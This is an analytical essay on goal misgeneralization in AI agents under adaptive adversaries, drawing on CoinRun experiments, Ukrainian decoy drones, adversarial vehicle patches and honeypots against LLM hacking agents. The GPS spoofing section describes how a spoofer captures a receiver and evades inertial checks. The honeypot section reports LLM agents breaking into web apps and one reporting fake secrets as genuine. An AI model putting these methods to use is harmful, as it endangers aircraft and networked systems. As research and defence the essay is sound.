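# Adaptive adversaries and the detection of goal misgeneralization in fielded AI agents

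## Proxy goals, distribution shift and opponents who adapt

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the agent) by trial and error. After the agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high reward more frequent. The designers write the reward to match their intended goal, but training only selects for behaviour, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour in a limited set of training situations. A proxy goal is a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to the same actions in nearly all training situations. Nothing goes visibly wrong until the conditions of use differ from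 the conditions of training, a change called distribution shift, in a way that makes the two goals lead to different actions.

In war, an opponent may cause that shift on purpose. An adaptive adversary observes how a system behaves and changes tactics in response. It can move or disguise the things an agent looks for, drown radio signals in noise (jamming), or send false signals that a sensor registers as real (spoofing). It isn't obvious whether this makes a proxy goal harder or easier to notice. It may be harder because the owner of a failed agent can readily blame interference instead of the agent's goals. It may be easier because an opponent looks for conditions in which the agent fails, including ones that peacetime testers never thought of.

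### How a proxy goal forms

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

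The reward was correct, so this differs from the better-known problem of a badly written reward. "Get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor either goal. Which one the agent learns then depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies often, because a proxy may rely on simpler features than the intended goal or may give the agent more frequent feedback. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different training algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed, because it had mostly collected coins by running into them on its way right.

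When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had held it fixed themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many features fixed without anyone deciding to, and one of their examples is the absence of a major world war. That example applies directly to a military agent trained in peacetime.

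Predicting which proxy an agent will learn is also hard. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that, across 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, shape generally influenced later preferences more strongly than colour did. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Both are toy experiments, and they used different networks and images, so I wouldn't treat their results as contradictory. But the disagreement suggests that a designer can't work out the proxy from first principles.

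Even after an agent has misgeneralized, identifying the proxy goal it learned can take a special experiment. The CoinRun agent might have learned "move right" or "go to the wall", and both goals produce the same behavior in ordinary levels. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right".

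### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues' definition has two conditions: the agent earns low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there looks like the pursuit of some goal. To make "looks like" precise they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent took:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

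The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$. Each term is the probability of the path if something were pursuing that goal, weighted by the goal's prior plausibility $\eta$. The right-hand sum does the same for "devices", fixed rules that turn each observation into an action with no goal behind them. If the left side is larger on average and reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. On a 20-by-20 grid, where both sums could be computed, a path that headed competently for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it happened on a familiar route had a probability of 0.07.

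The authors acknowledge that the method doesn't scale, because nobody knows a sensible prior over goals for a complex environment and the sums quickly become intractable. They also say that systems with several interacting agents don't fit the framework naturally, which is a problem for applying it to a battlefield. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "low". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest using the value that the owner would have got by deploying no agent as a yardstick. An agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still be better than having no agent.

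Shah and colleagues drop the probabilities and add a capability condition. For them, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one, even though it was capable of achieving the intended goal there. An agent counts as capable if it would need only a little extra tuning to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. If the agent has lost the competence to do the task under the new conditions, they call the failure capability misgeneralization, whatever the agent's goal. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal explicitly, because "goal" here means a description that fits the behaviour.

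One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is lost competence. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated perfectly well and followed it, piling up penalties that it could observe. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1; this one scored well below that. (The bad partner followed a script. It wasn't an adaptive adversary, though it's easy to imagine one in its place.)

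### Alpha and beta

How exposed an agent is depends on how often the two goals come apart, before and after deployment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this in terms of regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best result possible in that situation:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

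Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting, $\theta$ is the situation, and $V^R$ is the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate under the intended goal $R$. A situation is distinguishing if perfect pursuit of the proxy goal can leave regret above a chosen amount $C$. For example, a CoinRun level distinguishes the goals if the coin is on a ledge off the direct route, but not if it is against the end wall. The share of distinguishing situations is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in use. The worrying case is $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one.

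The paper proves that a small alpha leaves room for a wrong goal. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total always lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most alpha. Real training never reaches the optimum but stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of it. If alpha is no larger than that margin, the agent with the wrong goal counts as fully trained. In use, it can lose more than $C$ in a share beta of situations, so more than $\beta C$ on average. With alpha at 0.01, a margin of 0.02, $C$ at 0.5 and beta at 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in use. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability.

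For that one needs experiments, and they don't agree on a safe value of alpha. In three simulated maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training produced the wrong goal until alpha reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. CoinRun's 2% falls in between. (They propose to raise alpha automatically, by training against a simulated adversary that picks high-regret situations.)

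Alpha stays fixed after training until the owner retrains the agent, but an opponent can change beta. The opponent only needs to notice that the agent does badly under some condition and bring about more of that condition, which it can do without knowing the proxy goal.

### Four causes of one bad outcome

The following example is invented. A reconnaissance drone has learned, in a simulator, to find a mobile radar vehicle, photograph it and fly home. In the simulator the vehicles nearly always stood at the end of a dirt track. On a real mission the drone returns with sharp photographs of an empty clearing at the end of a track, while the radar stands among trees two kilometres away. Any of four causes could lie behind those photographs:

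- The drone learned a wrong goal. It flies to the ends of tracks, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level. Its sensors worked, its flying was fine, and the radar may well have passed through its camera's view on the way.
- The enemy fed a sensor false information. The drone had the right goal and good coordinates for the radar, but spoofed satellite-navigation signals shifted its estimate of its own position by two kilometres, and it searched the wrong patch of ground.
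- The drone lost competence. Snow covered the vehicle, the simulator never had snow, and the drone's image-recognition network couldn't pick the radar out. It searched until its battery ran low and photographed whatever lay below.
- Hardware or software failed. A camera mount jammed, say, or the mission-planning program mixed up two sets of coordinates. The drone would have failed in the same way under the exact conditions of its training.

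Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong one can make the problem worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen and one that scores the predictions. Better prediction usually reduces the loss of competence. But if the scoring part is biased, better prediction makes the agent better at planning toward the wrong goal. For example, an owner who blames the snow and improves the drone's flying and route-finding may only make it reach empty clearings faster.

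I didn't list enemy action as a separate cause because it can work through more than one of these. The enemy can spoof the drone's receiver, or jam its data link so badly that the drone loses competence. The enemy can also watch a few drones visit the ends of tracks and then park its radars in the woods. In that case no sensor gives a false reading, and the enemy has exposed a wrong goal the drone already had. So evidence of enemy action doesn't rule out a wrong goal.

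### Can anyone tell the causes apart in practice?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that the distinction between a wrong goal and lost competence holds outside toy settings. Her example is a medical system that learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours. This is a learned shortcut, a feature that predicted the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right. One could describe the system as competently pursuing the goal "detect rulers" or as incompetent at detecting tumours. She adds that observers see only behaviour and can't know what goal, if any, a system has learned.

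The drone has the same problem. If it never had to recognize a radar among trees, it may be unable to, and under Shah and colleagues' extra condition the failure would then count as lost competence rather than a wrong goal. To find out, the owner would have to recreate the conditions of the failure and see whether a little tuning fixes it. That's feasible in a simulator but may be impossible when the enemy chose the conditions and the drone was lost. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the two failures can't be cleanly separated, even in principle, in agents that set their own targets, because judging whether a target makes sense takes competence.

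I think the distinction between a wrong goal and lost competence survives, in weaker form. A wrong goal should produce orderly behaviour that carries over from one new situation to the next. Brown and Young tested something close to this. They fitted one preference score per object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But lost competence can be orderly too (the agent with the flipped view kept getting stuck in one place), so an orderly pattern is evidence of a wrong goal but not proof. Occasionally an owner can inspect the policy directly. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the agent's whole policy was a readable decision tree, which showed that the agent had learned to solve one fixed layout and not the general task. Most fielded neural networks are far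 too large to read that way.

In 2023, Hadshar found that every example of goal misgeneralization came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and she found no evidence of real-world harm. Shah and colleagues had offered one possible exception, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model may have learned "be informative" instead of "be helpful and harmless", or the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred the informative ones, in which case the feedback was at fault. The researchers asked one of the model's developers and still couldn't decide between these explanations, even though the failure was easy to see and no adversary was interfering.

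None of these works was designed to study weapons, and none shows a misgeneralized goal in a fielded one. An armed force that found one would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence either way. Hadshar also argues that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to reach deployment, since they would perform poorly. I find this less reassuring for weapons than for most products, because it assumes that the poor performance appears before deployment. It wouldn't if alpha were tiny and the tests resembled the training.

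### What counts as noticing

To notice that an agent has learned a wrong goal, its owner must see the failure and correctly attribute it to that goal. Researchers who test agents in games can see the failure in the score. The drone's owner gets photographs of an empty clearing, which look just like photographs of a place that never had a radar, and may learn about the trees much later or not at all.

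We can then ask how many missions or incidents the owner needs to notice the wrong goal, and whether an adaptive adversary raises or lowers that number. Suppose a share $\beta$ of missions contains a distinguishing situation in which the wrong goal spoils the result, and call each such mission an incident. Let $p$ be the chance that, after an incident, the owner sees the failure and blames the learned goal. If missions are independent, the owner needs an average of $1/p$ incidents, or $1/(\beta p)$ missions, to notice.

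The number of missions and the number of incidents it takes to notice a wrong goal can move in opposite directions. The following numbers are made up, and nobody has measured $p$ for any fielded agent as far as the works above show. A civilian operator with $\beta$ at 0.01 and $p$ at 0.5 needs 200 missions and 2 incidents. A military operator might face an opponent who has pushed $\beta$ up to 0.5, while its investigators, who can blame jamming and decoys, correctly identify the cause of only one incident in fifty. That operator needs 100 missions and 50 incidents. The opponent has halved the number of missions but multiplied the number of incidents by 25, so the claims that war exposes wrong goals quickly and that war hides them could both be right in this case.

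The formula is also too pessimistic because it assumes that investigators learn nothing from earlier incidents. An investigator can learn much more from photographs of ten empty clearings, all at the ends of tracks, than from a photograph of one, so $p$ should rise as similar incidents accumulate. How fast it rises depends on how alike the incidents look, which the opponent can partly control.

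## Decoys and altered conditions chosen by the enemy

Weather can raise beta just as an opponent can, but it does so independently of the proxy goal. Snow falls on radars at the ends of tracks and on radars in the woods alike, and how often it falls doesn't depend on how badly a reconnaissance drone performs in it. A hard winter can raise beta a lot, but retraining the drone on snowy scenes mostly solves the problem, because snow doesn't adapt to the retraining.

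An enemy starts with the failure it wants and looks for an easy way to cause it. Parking radars away from the ends of tracks takes a few minutes of driving and defeats the drone for as long as the enemy keeps doing it. After the owner retrains the drone, the enemy can look for mistakes in the new version. But the enemy must guess correctly what makes the drone fail and be able to create that situation with the resources it has.

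### What a clean test record is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An owner runs $N$ independent trials, and a share $\alpha$ of all test situations is distinguishing. The chance that the campaign contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none})=(1-\alpha)^{N}\approx e^{-\alpha N}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.001, a campaign of 1,000 trials has about a 37% chance of containing no distinguishing situation, and 3,000 trials reduce that chance to about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the owner needs about $3/\alpha$ trials for a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

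Both figures are optimistic. If testers recognize what went wrong in only half of the distinguishing situations they meet, 3,000 trials leave a 22% chance that nobody notices the wrong goal. The figures also depend on the trials being independent. If the 3,000 trials reuse 100 layouts of a test range, and the layout determines whether the two goals lead to different behavior, the campaign has effectively only 100 independent trials and a 90% probability of missing every distinguishing situation.

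If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the usual inference is that, with 95% confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. That is sound for missions drawn from the same mix as the trials, which may be roughly what a civilian operator gets, but in combat the enemy chooses much of the mix. The enemy may have had no reason to hide radars in the woods before the war, in which case beta is zero, and it can then raise beta to nearly one in the week it decides to hide them. The test figure protects the owner only if the distinguishing situation was rare in testing because it is hard to bring about, which is true of an eclipse but not of a radar parked in the wrong place.

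### Exploit the proxy openly, rarely or not yet

An enemy who knows the proxy has three options, and each looks different to the owner. Suppose (again with invented numbers) the drone fails on 20% of missions for ordinary reasons such as breakdowns and fog, and the owner eventually learns which missions failed.

If the enemy exploits the proxy openly, it moves all its radars at once and nearly every mission fails. Bad luck alone would produce five failures in a row only about 3 times in 10,000, so the owner knows within days that something has changed. The incidents also look alike, which makes the cause easier to find. This suits an enemy who needs the advantage only briefly, such as during an offensive.

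If the enemy exploits the proxy rarely, it might hide only its most valuable radars and spoil one mission in twenty, raising the failure rate from 20% to 24%. With a standard statistical test, the owner needs about 650 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, and even then learns only that failures have become more common. Each incident has a plausible ordinary explanation. The enemy gains less per mission this way, but it chooses which missions fail.

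The third option is to hold the knowledge back, as armed forces have long done with countermeasures. Beta stays at zero and the owner sees a clean record, which may persuade it to buy more of the same drone. But the enemy can't check its guess without a real trial, which would give the owner an incident to study, and a routine software update might remove the proxy without either side knowing.

Probing can take little effort, however. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a fake radio call that he made from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. He pretended to be in a trench whose status his side didn't know. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check. That one transmission revealed who held the trench. Maurin was probing people, but an enemy could test a guess about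 a learned agent's proxy goal in much the same way, with one decoy and one observer.

The view that an enemy exposes wrong goals faster than peacetime testing is most plausible when the enemy exploits those goals openly, and least plausible when it is patient and already confident of its guess about the agent's goals.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia's use of decoy drones against Ukraine is a well-documented case of an openly chosen shift. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, a sphere that reflects radar waves strongly back toward their source. The lens gives these cheap drones a radar echo close to that of an armed Shahed, the one-way attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The decoys first appeared in late July 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against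 Ukraine*.

Two counts put decoys at about 40% of Russian drone launches against Ukraine in December 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives 5,131 launches, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that works from Ukrainian Air Force reports, gives the same total and puts decoys at 38%. Maurin cites media reports of 50%. Ukrainian News reports that decoys can make up as much as 50% of a single mass launch, which is compatible with a monthly average near 40%.

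The purpose is partly economic. According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukrainian News, relaying data from Defense Express and Ukraine's Air Force, reports that the decoys have had much less effect than Moscow could have counted on. The Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

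No public source describes a learning agent in charge of these engagements, but one trained on data from before the summer of 2024 would have had an alpha close to zero, because until then "shoot at anything with a Shahed's echo" and "shoot at armed drones" led to nearly the same actions. Within a year and a half, decoys sent by the enemy produced roughly two in five of the echoes. That share is about as close as public figures come to a measured beta.

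The human crews don't seem to have had a wrong goal, or much of a false belief. Ukrinform's *AP*, a Ukrainian news agency's account of an Associated Press report, quotes the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat describing an incoming drone as "just a point on the radar". The crews know that many of the points are decoys but can't tell which, so it is reasonable to engage all of them. There would be reason to suspect a wrong goal if an agent fired even though its camera clearly showed a harmless foam drone.

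An agent that learned to ignore Gerberas would also be relying on a proxy, because not every Gerbera is a harmless decoy. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia has also used them for electronic intelligence and as attack drones, and that one downed in February 2026 carried mounts for small piloted drones. Russia has also mixed real and fake missiles on its Shaheds. After a Shahed with a real R-60 air-to-air missile appeared in late 2025, Russia began fitting mock-ups of the missile to others, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. An agent therefore could not rely for long on a rule that treats every visible missile as real or every one as fake.

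The Ukrainians noticed the decoys quickly, partly because the wreckage fell on their side of the front. Analysts could examine the downed drones, and the Air Force could publish counts of them. This case supports the view that an enemy exposes a weakness by exploiting it, but a reconnaissance drone that photographs an empty clearing behind enemy lines leaves its owner no such evidence.

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but he calls the effect of decoys on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also hypothesizes that a new false signature will work at first, until the other side has trained its system on confirmed examples. He founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so his admission that the effect has not been observed runs against his commercial interest and is easier to believe.

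### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023, reproduced in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Some missiles steer by comparing sensor images with a stored picture of the target. The War Zone's own analysis, in *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, is that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared outline and spoil the match.

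Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later gave a similar explanation. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". According to the fuller quotation in SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, she offered this as a "classic unclassified example" of how such models fail, although The War Zone's headline treats it as confirmation. Russia has never explained the practice. Her remark is good evidence that a US official finds the explanation credible, but she cited no test and no missile that missed, so the effect on fielded seekers is still only a proposal in the public record.

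If the tyres do work, the seeker fails to find an aircraft that is there, which is a false belief or a loss of competence. An image-matching missile follows a rule that engineers wrote, so it has no learned goal that could be wrong. Many of the drones now used in Ukraine seem to work in a related way. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drones that compare camera images with uploaded examples and steer toward the match. Other experts in the article expect to keep a human operator involved.

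An owner can respond to the tyres by retraining its models on pictures of tyre-covered aircraft. Xataka On points out that the enemy could then lay a different object on the wings.

### Printed patterns on vehicles

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) measures more directly how a shift chosen by an adversary affects a learned detector, using civilian cars. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that they had tuned to find vehicles from above, with full access to its internals. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted a coloured pattern to lower the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present, while keeping the pattern smooth and its colours printable. One pattern went on the roof, and another ran in strips around the car without touching it.

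They first pasted the patterns into images and also simulated snow, rain, fog, brightness changes and autumn colours, so natural shifts and shifts chosen by an enemy can be compared on the same detector. The scores below are mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding the vehicles and penalizes false alarms, with a maximum of 100%.

| What the detector met | Without weather | With simulated weather |
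|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 56% | 34% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20% | 16% |
| Optimized pattern on the roof | 6% | 7% |
| Random strips around the car | 27% | 18% |
| Optimized strips around the car | 7% | 10% |

The detector lost 22 points to weather alone and 50 to the optimized roof pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimization. The detector's confidence scores support that, since the optimized pattern cut confidence by 73% and a random one by 29%. By the measure in the table, however, a random roof pattern was enough to cause 36 of the 50 points of damage.

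For the physical test, they printed the patterns, put them on or around three cars, and filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres, collecting 7,351 frames. On a side street, roof patterns cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its value for the bare cars. Strips around the car reduced it less, to 43% in one case and 75% in another, probably because they are more sensitive to small errors in placement and viewpoint. In a car park, the roof patterns were less consistent, with values from 21% to 75%. The comparison was with bare cars, not cars under a random print, so some of the drop may come from covering the roof with anything.

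Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, reach a much less alarming result with stricter controls. They optimized roof decals using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, pasted them into simulated aerial images, and subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size. The optimized decals made each of the four detectors miss at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than ordinary decals did. Ordinary decals accounted for between half and nine tenths of the raw effect. Models that label every pixel of an image were sometimes far more vulnerable. On one of them, attack success fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. A test with real printed decals detected no effect, but it couldn't rule out a rate as high as 13%, so it is consistent with the simulated rate of 12%.

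They also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the exact scene. A pattern fitted to a single image, without the printing constraints, made the model lose 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the pattern. A pattern that had to work for every vehicle and altitude made it lose 6.5%. An enemy who knows precisely where and when the drone will look can do more damage than one who has to print a single decal for a whole fleet.

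Neither experiment involved a wrong goal. A detector only reports whether it sees a vehicle, and a drone that relied on one would fly past the covered car because the detector had not reported it. The strips are a partial exception, because a detector that loses a car when someone changes the ground beside it has evidently learned to rely on the surroundings. That flaw comes from training, but it is a flaw in recognition, not in goals. The two would be harder to tell apart in a drone that a single network steers directly from camera images, with no separate detector to inspect.

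### Honeypots for AI agents

Computer security offers a test with actual agents in reversed roles, where the AI agent attacks and the defender chooses the conditions it meets. A honeypot is a fake system or credential meant to attract intruders.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to break into web applications with known critical flaws, without telling them what the flaws were. To prepare the defence before each attack, one instance of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's source code and listed the places an attacker would probably try, and another planned fake pages, links and passwords. During the attack, a simple program called the router monitored the traffic. Once a visitor touched a fake item or attacked one of the listed places, the router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application that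 held a fake secret.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application broken into, no defence | With honeypot and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX, a hacking framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, ran here on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only 31 of the 40 ARTEX runs behind the first zero were valid. The researchers developed the defence on the tasks in the first row, so the last row is the fairer test. Roh and colleagues ran each task once per condition. They also didn't compare their design with a router that blocks suspects, so the results don't show that deceiving an agent works better than blocking it.

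In 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's attack worked on the isolated copy while the real application stayed intact. This is a clear case of false belief, since the agent competently pursued its operator's goal against the wrong machine. The error is hard to notice because the operator sees what looks like a successful break-in.

ARTEX's reports are harder to classify. Across the two versions of the defence that Roh and colleagues tested, it reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those runs it hadn't broken into anything. In five of the 30 reports, ARTEX called some other item a decoy. In one, it worked out that a leaked administrator password was fake because the login failed, then reported the planted key from the same file. ARTEX may have believed the key was real, or it may have learned something like "report strings that look like secrets",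 which would be a proxy for reporting real ones. Roh and colleagues didn't test for this proxy or reconstruct the order in which the agent encountered the items. Claude Opus 4.8, under a slightly different brief, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

An earlier experiment with a much older model, in *Perry* (2025), suggests the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 under each of three decoy arrangements, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearer result is that about 90% of the agent's commands went to decoys.

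A defender who plants decoys still has to guess correctly what the attacker will go for. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed decoys beside a real leak of a service key. In a single run of each of two decoy modes, a small language model ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. In a larger test with another small model, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open and in none of 20 after Ghifiardi had closed it. Replacing the closed leak with a fake key prevented no further thefts, but it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. Roh and colleagues' defenders could guess less accurately because ARTEX tried so many things. Their lists of likely targets included the actual flaw in only 22 of 39 cases, but on the tasks that ARTEX had won without the defence, it ran into some other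 trap whenever the list missed the flaw.

One of Ghifiardi's runs looks more like a wrong goal than anything in the drone or camouflage cases, because the agent had all the information it needed for its task. This legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the page with the planted key, used that key instead and lost its access. It may still have believed the planted key was better, and this was one run of a small model. In a run with a different small model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone.

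## GPS spoofing and the loss of the RQ-170 in 2011

GPS spoofing can mislead an aircraft much as the isolated copy of the application misled ARTEX. A false satellite signal corrupts the aircraft's estimate of its position, so it flies competently toward the place its operator chose but ends up somewhere else. The best-known alleged case is the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran in 2011. Iran claims that it steered the drone to the ground, US officials blame a malfunction, and the public evidence is inconclusive.

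### How a false signal moves an aircraft

A GPS receiver measures how long radio signals from several satellites take to reach it. Each delay gives a distance (one microsecond corresponds to about 300 metres), and from the distances the receiver computes its position, velocity and time. The signals are faint when they arrive, and the civilian ones follow a published format and carry no proof of origin. Todd Humphreys, director of the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, compared the civilian signals to Monopoly money in his July 2012 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives.

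Todd Humphreys's laboratory built a device that imitates GPS signals, and *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) explains how it takes over a receiver. The spoofer first tracks the real satellites to calculate which signals should be reaching the target's antenna. It then transmits copies that match the real signals to within a few metres but are too weak for the receiver to register. Next it raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the originals, and the receiver starts to follow them. The spoofer can then gradually shift the timing of the copies, which shifts the position the receiver computes. The team counts a receiver as completely captured once every false signal is either 2 microseconds (about 600 metres) out of step with the real one or ten times as strong.

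Many receivers compare the satellite signals with one another and discard any that are inconsistent with the rest. This check fails against a spoofer that forges all the signals consistently. Humphreys put the cost of the parts at $1,000 to $2,000 and estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a device from scratch in a year. A crude attack needs only a commercial signal simulator, but it causes an abrupt change that the target can detect more easily.

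The autopilot does the rest. Suppose it has orders to hold a position $x_c$. If the aircraft's true position is $x$ and the spoofer has added a false shift $s$, the autopilot works with the estimate

$$\hat{x}=x+s$$

The autopilot steers until its estimated position $\hat{x}$ equals the commanded position $x_c$, which leaves the aircraft at $x=x_c-s$, where $s$ is the offset added by the false signal. If that signal makes the altitude estimate 15 metres too high, the autopilot descends 15 metres to correct an error that doesn't exist. Its records would show the aircraft exactly at its commanded position, so an owner who has only those records couldn't detect the spoofing.

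This simple version assumes that the aircraft navigates by civilian GPS alone. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which a spoofer can't copy because it can't predict their code. An attacker can still jam them, and the outcome then depends on how the designers programmed the aircraft to respond. If it falls back on civilian GPS, the attacker can spoof those signals.

Inertial navigation is the other main obstacle. An inertial system tracks an aircraft's movement by measuring its accelerations and rotations and adding them up. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but small errors accumulate. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, in *Чи може Україна глушити російські балістичні ракети?* ("Can Ukraine jam Russian ballistic missiles?"), cites an estimate for the 9M720, the export version of Russia's Iskander-M missile. Using inertial guidance alone, half of the missiles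 would land within about 200 metres of a target 300 kilometres away. With satellite corrections, modern missiles of this type can reliably strike within 5 to 10 metres.

A spoofer can also exploit those corrections by making the false position drift slowly enough that the difference looks like ordinary inertial error. Humphreys estimated that a spoofer could impose a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared on a small drone without failing a comparison with its inertial sensors, against perhaps 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better sensors. Over one minute, those accelerations would produce false shifts of 900 and 180 metres. Better sensors therefore slow the attack, but only if the aircraft's software checks for suspicious accelerations.

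### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, Humphreys's team tried the method on a flying aircraft at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type that police forces use. The spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres away. While the drone hovered at 50 or 60 feet (the team's accounts differ), the spoofer captured its receiver and introduced a false upward drift, so the flight controller made the drone dive. At about 10 feet, a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash.

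The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter, not GPS. But its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next altitude, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter reading, and the false speed was enough to force the drone down. The altimeter, which the attacker hadn't touched, failed to protect the aircraft, apparently because the software blended the two readings instead of treating their disagreement as a warning. Adding sensors to a drone therefore won't by itself tell its owner that an enemy has interfered.

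Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as unprotected and the conditions as ideal, while Shepard and colleagues stress that they flew the drone as sold. These descriptions are compatible because the standard product had no effective defence against spoofing. The team controlled the drone only briefly. Once a spoofer has captured the receiver, its operator has to act as the pilot and know the target's true position to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues conclude that a spoofer can easily crash a drone but can't easily steer it with precision.

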